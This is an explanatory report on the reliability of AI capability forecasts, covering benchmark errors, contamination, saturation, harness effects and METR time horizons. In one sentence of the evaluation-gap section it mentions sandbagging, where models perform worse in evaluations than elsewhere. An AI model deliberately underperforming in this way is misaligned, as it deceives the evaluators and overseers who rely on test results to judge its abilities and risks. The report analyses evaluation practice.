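# How reliable are forecasts of AI capabilities and their effects on society?

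## What AI forecasts are made from and how they are judged

AI forecasts estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a future date and how this will affect jobs, science, security and the economy. Academic researchers, AI companies, government bodies, investors and volunteers on prediction websites all make them. Some forecasts give a date, such as the year by which machines will do most paid work. Others give a quantity, such as the score the best system will reach on a certain exam next December, or a probability, such as a 20% chance that a named event happens before 2030.

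*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, describes the main methods. Forecasters survey experts, pool the guesses of crowds or of traders who bet on outcomes, build models that project from the growth of computing power, or extend a fitted trend beyond the data (extrapolation). (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and its human authors checked and revised it.) All of these methods depend on data, such as test scores, spending figures, opinions, wage statistics and results from experiments on people at work. A fault in the data passes into the forecast unless someone notices and corrects for it.

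### From a test score to a changed economy

AI forecasters may predict a test score, a capability in real work, or an effect on society. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A capability in real work is a system's ability to do tasks somebody needs done, when files are messy, instructions are vague and mistakes have consequences. Effects on society include changes in employment, output, prices and crime. People arguing about AI in public constantly switch between the three, often within a sentence.

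An invented example shows the gap between a benchmark score and an effect on society. Suppose a benchmark has 400 insurance claims with known correct settlements, and the best AI system settles 60% of them correctly. A forecaster expects this to reach 90% within two years. She infers that the system will then be able to handle most of an insurer's claims, and therefore that insurers will soon employ a third fewer claims handlers.

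She needs more than the benchmark score to predict how the system will affect the job market. To predict how well it will work in an office, she needs to know whether real claims resemble the 400 in the test or arrive with pages missing and from claimants who lie. To predict its effect on jobs, she also needs to know what regulators will allow, how the system's price compares with wages, how long insurers will take to rebuild their procedures, and whether cheaper claims handling will lead them to sell more policies and so receive more claims.

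Suppose she gives a probability of 0.8 that the system reaches the 90% score. If it does, she gives a probability of 0.5 that it can cope with real claims, and if it can, a probability of 0.4 that the job cuts follow. The probability that the whole chain comes true is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. If she were as confident about the job cuts as about the score, she would overstate the chance of this outcome by a factor of five.

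Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system, from when products and workflows use it and when it measurably affects productivity, labor markets or security. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. One researcher might predict artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, while an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Sarma and colleagues, who use AGI to mean systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, write that the two "may both be correct".

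The delay between a capability and its effects can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this interval applies to software, which companies can distribute almost instantly, and they point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. But user counts measure adoption and don't show how much more, or how much better, those users produce.

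The evidence also gets thinner along the chain. Sarma and colleagues rate common signals for robustness, giving high marks to trends in computing power and to capital investment, and low marks to forecasts of economic impact and to specific predicted dates for AGI. The marks reflect how consistent and independent a signal is, not how often it has led to a correct prediction.

### The evaluation gap

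According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, a system's performance in tests before its release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. The report calls this the "evaluation gap". It gives the example of a model that has 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark but may still be unable to build a working software application.

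Bengio and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the skill they claim to measure, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model find the right answer by a shortcut. Second, even a sound benchmark leaves out the conditions in which people use a model. In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a system will fail once very different people use it for different purposes.

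Bengio and colleagues think tests generally make systems look more useful than they are. But experimenters have seen models do worse in an evaluation than elsewhere, which is known as sandbagging. Results also depend on the exact prompt and test examples, so a failure under one set-up doesn't prove that the system lacks the ability. Forecasters therefore can't correct benchmark scores by subtracting a fixed amount. Bengio and colleagues also note that even if benchmark results were easy to predict, their consequences outside the laboratory would still be highly uncertain.

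### Quality, age and incentive

Three properties of an input decide how much weight it can bear in a forecast.

An input to a forecast is of high quality if it measures what it is meant to measure, with little error. Random error scatters measurements around the true value and so widens the forecast's range, while bias pushes them all in the same direction and so shifts the forecast.

The invented insurance benchmark illustrates both. If the system's true success rate on claims of this kind is 60%, its score on a random sample of 400 claims has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and an honest forecaster would report a range of roughly 55% to 65%. A test with 4,000 claims would cut the standard error to about 0.8 points. But suppose the answers to a tenth of the claims had leaked into the system's training data, and it gets all of those right. The expected score then rises to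 64%. A larger test doesn't correct this error. If a tenth of 4,000 claims had leaked, the expected score would still be 64%, and the range around it would be narrower and therefore more misleading.

Averaging many forecasts likewise cancels independent random errors but leaves a shared bias in place. Sarma and colleagues say the evidence is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. They also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. If survey respondents, traders and modelers have all been looking at the same benchmark scores, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests.

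The age of data is the time between their collection and their use. The collection date, or fieldwork date, can be well before publication. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited 2047 as the median answer in the most recent large expert survey for when machines will outperform humans at every task, but the experts had answered in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025, so a reader in October 2026 is relying on material at least ten months old. Its cut-off fell in the middle of a 25-day period in which four leading laboratories each released a major new model.

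Old data systematically understate anything that grows fast. If some measure of AI doubles every six months, a year-old figure is a quarter of the present value. The error is small for quantities that barely change.

Whoever produces a figure may have an incentive for it to come out high or low. An AI company can gain customers and investors from a high score on a coding test. It may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities if a high one would require it to add costly safeguards before release. Critics of the industry and organizations that warn of its dangers also have audiences and funders, which can give them incentives of their own. These incentives don't show that a particular figure is wrong, but they suggest whether to check for an error that makes it too high or too low.

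Incentives also affect what gets published. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know how their models did in internal evaluations but keep much of that information inside the company. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms that invest the most in AI are often the ones that make the boldest claims about timing. Their spending therefore does not independently confirm their forecasts, though it can seem more credible than words because they lose money if the bet fails.

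A forecast can help bring about what it predicts, in which case its accuracy partly reflects its influence. Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips became a planning target for the semiconductor industry, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

### Scoring a forecast

Judging whether a forecast was right requires resolution criteria, the rules that decide how the question turned out. These are harder to write than they look. One sample question in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, is about an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country and "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The question specifies an amount, a place and a deadline, but someone must still decide whose cost estimate counts and how many people must blame AI for the disaster to be "widely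 attributed" to it.

Stricter wording also has a drawback. Prediction platforms replace "reaching AGI", which cannot be checked as worded, with a list of concrete achievements. Sarma and colleagues argue that this list is narrower than what most people mean by AGI and easier to complete, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

One standard for judging probability forecasts is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Calibration isn't enough by itself. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting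 Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) therefore instructs language models both to be well calibrated and to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

The usual measure that rewards both came out of meteorology. Verifying weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the problem at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score in its common form is

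(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 10% to an event that then happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Someone who said 50% scores 0.25, and someone who said 90% scores 0.01. Averaging over many questions gives a forecaster's record.

Because the score squares the error, a forecaster can expect her best (lowest) score when she announces the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has probability q and announces p. The score she should expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her choice of p affects only (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and grows as p moves away from q in either direction.

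A single bad score proves little. Someone who correctly puts the chance of an event at 10% will get a bad score of 0.81 one time in ten and a good score of 0.01 the other nine times, for an average of 0.09. Telling bad judgment from bad luck takes many resolved questions, and long-range forecasts about AI don't have them yet. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute could score only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them short-term. Sarma and colleagues caution that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, well-specified questions may not be well calibrated on an unprecedented event decades away.

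Brier scores are comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions, or questions of about the same difficulty. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists results from ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions about real events, on which the general public averaged 0.121 and superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, averaged 0.096. Both are far better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question. But on a set of questions where only one event in ten happens, a person who answers 10% every time would score 0.09, better than the superforecasters' average, without knowing anything about the individual events.

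Forecasts of quantities also need to be compared with a simple baseline. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40% two years ago, 50% last year and 60% now, and an expert predicts 75% for next year. If the result is 72%, the expert missed by 3 points. That is much better than assuming no change, which would have missed by 12, but slightly worse than extending the trend, which would have given 70% and missed by 2.

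### Too high and too low at once

A forecast about AI often contains several claims along the chain, so it can be too low on one and too high on another. In the insurance office, for example, a forecaster might predict a benchmark score of 75% and a 30% fall in the number of claims handlers. If the score is 92% by the target date and the number of handlers has fallen by only 4%, an observer who follows benchmarks will conclude that AI was underestimated, and one who follows employment will conclude that it was overhyped. Both are right, because they are judging different parts of the forecast, and they need not disagree about any fact.

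Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers risk both underestimating capabilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances that may never lead to practical applications. A verdict such as "AI was overhyped" therefore means little unless readers know whose forecast failed, over what period, and whether it concerned a score, a piece of work or an effect on society. Differences on these points may explain part of the dispute between the writers Benjamin Todd and Ramez Naam over whether AI has recently exceeded expectations or fallen short of them.

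## Benchmark scores: faulty questions, leaked answers and test settings

A benchmark score can misstate how well a model performs the benchmark's own tasks, whether or not those tasks resemble real work. Faulty questions, a small computing budget and unsuitable test software usually lower the score, while leaked answers raise it. Several of these errors can affect the same score, and their size changes as models improve, so a forecaster who extrapolates from past scores carries the errors into the forecast.

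### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies have widely used to report how well their models write software. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before a human programmer dealt with it, and must change the code to resolve the issue. The change must pass two groups of tests that the model cannot see. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

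OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many faults remained. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human.

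The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In a task from the programming tool pylint, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the task description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests cover work that the description leaves out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a code change that dealt with three issues, and the tests cover all three even though the description includes only one.

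The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were those its own model, o3, kept failing, and impossible tasks would be concentrated in that group. Since o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, few of them can be impossible, though some may have tests so loose that incorrect code passes.

About a month before the audit, Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks and tracks trends in AI, had put the error rate at 5–10%, citing other analyses, and doubted that faulty tasks were keeping scores near 80%. A perfect programmer could expect to score 95% if 5% of the tasks are impossible, 90% if 10% are, and 83.6% if 16.4% (82 tasks) are. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Assuming that none of its passes were on faulty tasks, the system with that score had solved 85% of the sound tasks if the error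 rate was 5%, and 97% if it was 16.4%. AI systems therefore still had a fair way to go on this benchmark if the lower rate was right, but had almost finished it if the higher rate was.

Faulty tasks also bend a trend. If a share e of the tasks is impossible and a system solves a share a of the rest, its score is

(1 − e) × a

With e at 16.4%, a system that solves 20% of the sound tasks scores 16.7%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. A system that solves 95% of them scores 79%. The error grows as systems improve, so scores level off before ability does. In the six months before the audit, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which a forecaster could easily have mistaken for a slowdown in AI.

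If the audit is right, any score far above 83.6% is suspicious. Even a system that solves all 418 sound tasks must also pass 57 of the 82 faulty ones to score 95%, and 77 of them to score 99%. A good programmer might sometimes guess the name of a hidden function from the style of the surrounding code, but is very unlikely to do so that often. Scores near 100% therefore suggest that many of the answers were in the system's training data, unless OpenAI's engineers were too quick to call tasks impossible.

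Models had already passed some of these tasks by the time of the audit. In Epoch AI's runs, at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. If that share holds for all 500, that is 435 tasks, 17 more than the number of sound ones. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

Faulty tasks can lower a model's score while leaked answers raise it, so the two errors can partly offset each other. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, 82 of them faulty, and a model passes 400, or 80%. If 31 of those passes were on faulty tasks and happened only because the model had seen the answers, it solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. The published score therefore understates its success on sound tasks, but without the leaked answers the score would have been 74%.

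After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these, a researcher made the final judgment, and this review found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%).

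Models can pass some of the broken tasks. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, and the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Leaked answers could explain some of those passes. Others could come from tests that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes, which raises scores. The engineers gave this as the main problem in 9.4% of the whole benchmark. A forecaster therefore can't correct a SWE-bench Pro score by assuming a ceiling of 70%, and OpenAI doesn't offer a corrected score.

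OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks, so the company benefits if an audit finds that a model failed because the test was faulty. But OpenAI published worked examples from the first audit that outsiders can check, and the second audit contradicted advice the company had given five months earlier.

Similar faults turned up in FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Many of them would take a specialist hours or days. Reviewers for Epoch AI first rechecked a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which leaves 338.

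The first estimate was too low by a factor of eight. Expert mathematicians had made it from a random sample, so they evidently missed most of the errors in the questions they checked. An estimated error rate includes only the mistakes that reviewers can find, and AI systems have recently become good at finding them. Published error rates for other difficult benchmarks may be too low for the same reason.

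Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores but left the ranking of the models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's announcement. Higher scores are to be expected, since a wrong answer key marks a correct solution as a failure. The similar ranking is also plausible, because every good model loses the same point. Such errors do more damage to a forecast that the best model will reach 70% by a certain date than to a claim that one model is better than another. They can also complicate the scoring of such a forecast, because a prediction about the old version may have to be judged by results on the new one.

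### Leaked answers

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because developers train language models on enormous collections of text and code from the internet. The bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, the human programmers' solutions and the release notes describing them are all on public websites, so a developer who gathers public code is likely to gather the answers too.

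One sign of contamination is knowledge that a model could not have got from the task. In one SWE-bench task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning on the task, recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software. The model may not have memorized the solution, but information from the release notes was enough for it to pass a test that most programmers would have failed.

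OpenAI also searched for leaks systematically. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, solution and tests, and had it question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out what they had memorized. Another model judged how much task-specific information they revealed, and a further check on the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 had not given away the answer in its questions. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and exact solution of one task when given only the task's identification number.

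This method establishes that particular tasks leaked. It doesn't measure how many points the leaks were worth, because a model may have memorized the solution to a task that it could have solved anyway. If a share c of the questions has leaked, and the system would have solved a share p of those questions without help, the leak adds at most

c × (1 − p)

to the score. In the earlier insurance example, a tenth of the claims had leaked and the system could settle 60% of them anyway, so its score rose by 4 points. Had it been able to settle 95% of them, the same leak would have added half a point. Had it been able to settle only 10%, the leak would have added 9.

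Leaks should be more common on old questions, because people have had more time to copy and discuss them and more models have training data from after the questions were published. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the economics of AI testing, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that easy questions also leak more than hard ones. They reason that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while specialists write hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. The argument is reasonable, but they don't measure the difference, and OpenAI's audit found leaks on tasks that were close to impossible. By the formula above, a leak on a hard question also adds more to a strong model's score than a leak on an easy one, so a few leaked hard questions can distort the score more than many leaked easy ones.

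For forecasts, the growth of contamination matters as much as its level. If each new model has seen more of a fixed benchmark than the previous model had, scores rise faster than ability, and forecasts extrapolated from those scores will be too high.

Keeping the questions secret helps protect a benchmark, but somebody always has access to them. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see their solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on the questions. The holdout set at least allows a check, because it would be suspicious if a model did much better on the questions OpenAI could see than on equally hard ones it couldn't.

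Another way to avoid leaked answers is to use unsolved problems, which have no solutions to leak. Epoch AI has built a newer benchmark from 68 mathematics problems that had no known solution as of August 2026. Solutions will eventually appear and enter training data. Epoch can then exclude every problem solved before a model's training data ended and compare all models on the rest, but this will leave fewer problems in the benchmark over time.

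### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, scores 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Tier 4 has 43 problems, so the next model can solve only about one more than Astra, however much better it is at mathematics. A chart of Tier 4 scores will therefore level off in late 2026 even if models keep improving.

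Esposito and Zhang express the loss of information in a formula. The power of a question to tell the best systems apart is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the capability of the best systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. The function φ is highest at zero and falls away on both sides. A question that every system gets right tells testers nothing about which is better, and neither does a question that every system gets wrong. As c rises, the informative part of the benchmark moves toward its hardest questions and eventually runs out. The formula is a way of setting out the argument and doesn't come from fitting data.

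The most systematic count of saturated benchmarks so far comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who examined 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them taken from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They compared the best score on each, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and asked whether the gap was large next to the statistical uncertainty, SE:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

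S is close to 1 when the top five scores are nearly indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an S of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on how the uncertainty is calculated. The usual standard error shrinks as the number of questions, n, grows. Akhtar and colleagues replaced n with its square root in the formula so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. If a benchmark has 500 questions and the best model scores 80% and the fifth best 75%, their method gives an S of 0.85, which counts as highly saturated. Using n itself gives an S of 0.03, which counts as barely saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues tried using n, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Their results are therefore better evidence for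 how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

The measure also depends only on how close together the top scores are. Five models that all score about 20% would produce a high S, even though models could still improve a lot on the benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation and admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

They found that 42.9% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. The figure for the newer group is more useful to forecasters, because it suggests that many benchmarks stop separating the best models within two years, and many AI forecasts look further ahead than that. Benchmarks with secret questions were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample contained only four with secret questions,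 too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower S for a larger n when the gap between the scores is the same.

If a saturated benchmark has sound questions that cover a skill well, its near-perfect scores mean that models have mastered that skill. To measure how far they have gone beyond that level, a forecaster needs a harder test and a way to link its scores to the old ones.

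### Harness and budget

To take most modern benchmarks, a language model needs a harness, the software that gives it the task and tools, stores what it has done so far and determines when it stops. Changing the harness can affect a score more than moving to a new generation of models.

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores depend on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long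 history when it no longer fits. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, by how much reasoning the testers set the model to do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in their columns. Astra scored higher on the lowest setting with the adapter than on the highest setting without it. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

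OpenAI had worked out the reason in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software at that time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history instead of cutting it raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score. However, ARC Prize, an independent tester, later found a large gap in the same direction with Astra, which supports OpenAI's explanation.

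ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, arguing that it treats all companies alike and that a truly general system should manage without special help. OpenAI answers that customers use its models with these features switched on. The Standard harness suits comparisons between companies' models or over time, because those require the same harness throughout. Someone forecasting what customers will be able to do next year should give more weight to the harness those customers will use.

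Scores from the two harnesses are not directly comparable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. That is still very large, but a trend drawn through the mismatched figures would be far too steep.

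Scores also depend on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may use on each task, which most tests limit. Epoch AI allows a million tokens for each FrontierMath problem, and once a model has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message. A model may fail because it can't solve the problem or because it needed more tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to separate these explanations. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens per task on five benchmarks, condensed a run's history when it grew too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right.

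Raising the limit from the usual one million tokens to ten million added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to five million tokens added 11.9 points. On SWE-bench Pro, where the usual limit is already about 16 million tokens, nearly doubling it added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that longer runs of the kind they tried do little to raise scores on this benchmark. Broken tasks may be part of the reason, since more computing power doesn't help a model guess an unstated requirement.

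The two large gains are rough estimates. The FrontierMath test used only 12 problems, so each one counted for more than 8 points, and the 11.7-point gain had a margin of error of 11.0 points. The figures also combine runs in which the models were told whether they were right with runs in which they weren't. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't pick out the right one from a dozen attempts. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

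The difference between generations of models matters more for forecasting. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving. On a separate set of 71 computer-security tasks, all ten models the institute tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A low limit therefore holds back new models more than old ones. Testers who keep the same limit for years will understate both progress and the latest model's ability.

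Both the harness and the budget are part of capability elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. When elicitation is weak, the score is a lower bound on what the system can do. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because a criminal group or a government may spend far more on a single task than a tester did. A score can also go out of date without any change to the model. OpenAI tripled the result for GPT-5.6 Sol by changing two settings. But a score that took tens of millions of tokens, repeated attempts and hints about which answers were right overstates the performance an ordinary customer will get.

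### Whether the score measures the ability

Even if the questions are sound, nothing has leaked, and the harness and budget suit the purpose, a score may fail to measure the ability it is named after. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test reflects what it is meant to measure, such as intelligence or a personality trait, which nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2025) applies the idea to AI in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis. He argues that people care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it does on a particular benchmark, because that ability determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

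Kearns cites several studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem, or rephrasing a question, drastically changed language models' scores. A model's score on one wording may therefore be weak evidence of its general skill. Test scores are often a reliable guide to people's abilities, because a student who can solve hard algebra problems can nearly always solve the same problems with different names in them.

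Combining many benchmarks should reduce the influence of any one test's peculiarities, but it is hard to do well. Researchers have borrowed a method from psychology that explains a large number of scores by a few hidden abilities. Kearns found that when they apply it to language models, the main "ability" it produces largely reflects the size of the model. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so their scores on mathematics, logic and language rise together, and the method can't separate a gain in mathematical skill from a general effect of size. He proposes a model that first accounts for size and then estimates separate abilities, allowing for errors in the scores. On results from a public leaderboard, it predicted performance on benchmarks that were not used to fit it better than an existing method based on size and scores. This is a useful test of validity for forecasters, although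 predicting one benchmark from others is very different from predicting how a system will do at work.

ARC-AGI-3 measures less than its name suggests. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and leave out most of the complexity of the real world. Astra's score is good evidence that it can quickly learn a new game of this kind, but much weaker evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar job, where the rules may change and part of the work is deciding on the goal.

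## Time horizons: measuring AI by the length of task it can complete

METR, a research nonprofit, tries to measure AI systems in units of human time, because nobody can convert a score such as 60% on a set of math problems into an amount of human work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the 50% horizon for several models, including 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

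METR's chart of these horizons against models' release dates has been unusually influential for a technical measurement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say the chart helped start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development. The chart gives forecasters an intuitive unit, but its horizons are statistical estimates, and those for the newest models are the least certain.

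### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or computer security. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no usable times for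 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. METR estimates h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Tasks from large families get less weight, so that twenty variations on one task don't count as twenty independent tests. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

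The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and rearranging,

(t/h)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and each doubling of task length lowers the natural logarithm of its odds of success by 0.6. Then β is 0.6 / ln 2, or about 0.87, and the 80% horizon is 10 × (1/4)^(1/0.87), or about 2 hours. The curve implies that the model completes 88% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour tasks. If each doubling lowered the log odds by 0.4 and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 80% horizon would be 54 minutes.

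### What a 12-hour horizon means

A model with a 12-hour horizon may spend less than 12 hours on a task that would take a person that long. According to METR, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go instead of by trial and error. Each task must also be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand separate one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves.

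The model's chance of success also varies from one 12-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included its horizon at the time. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks belong to which group would get much more out of the model than the 50% figure suggests, but one who couldn't would have to check all of its work.

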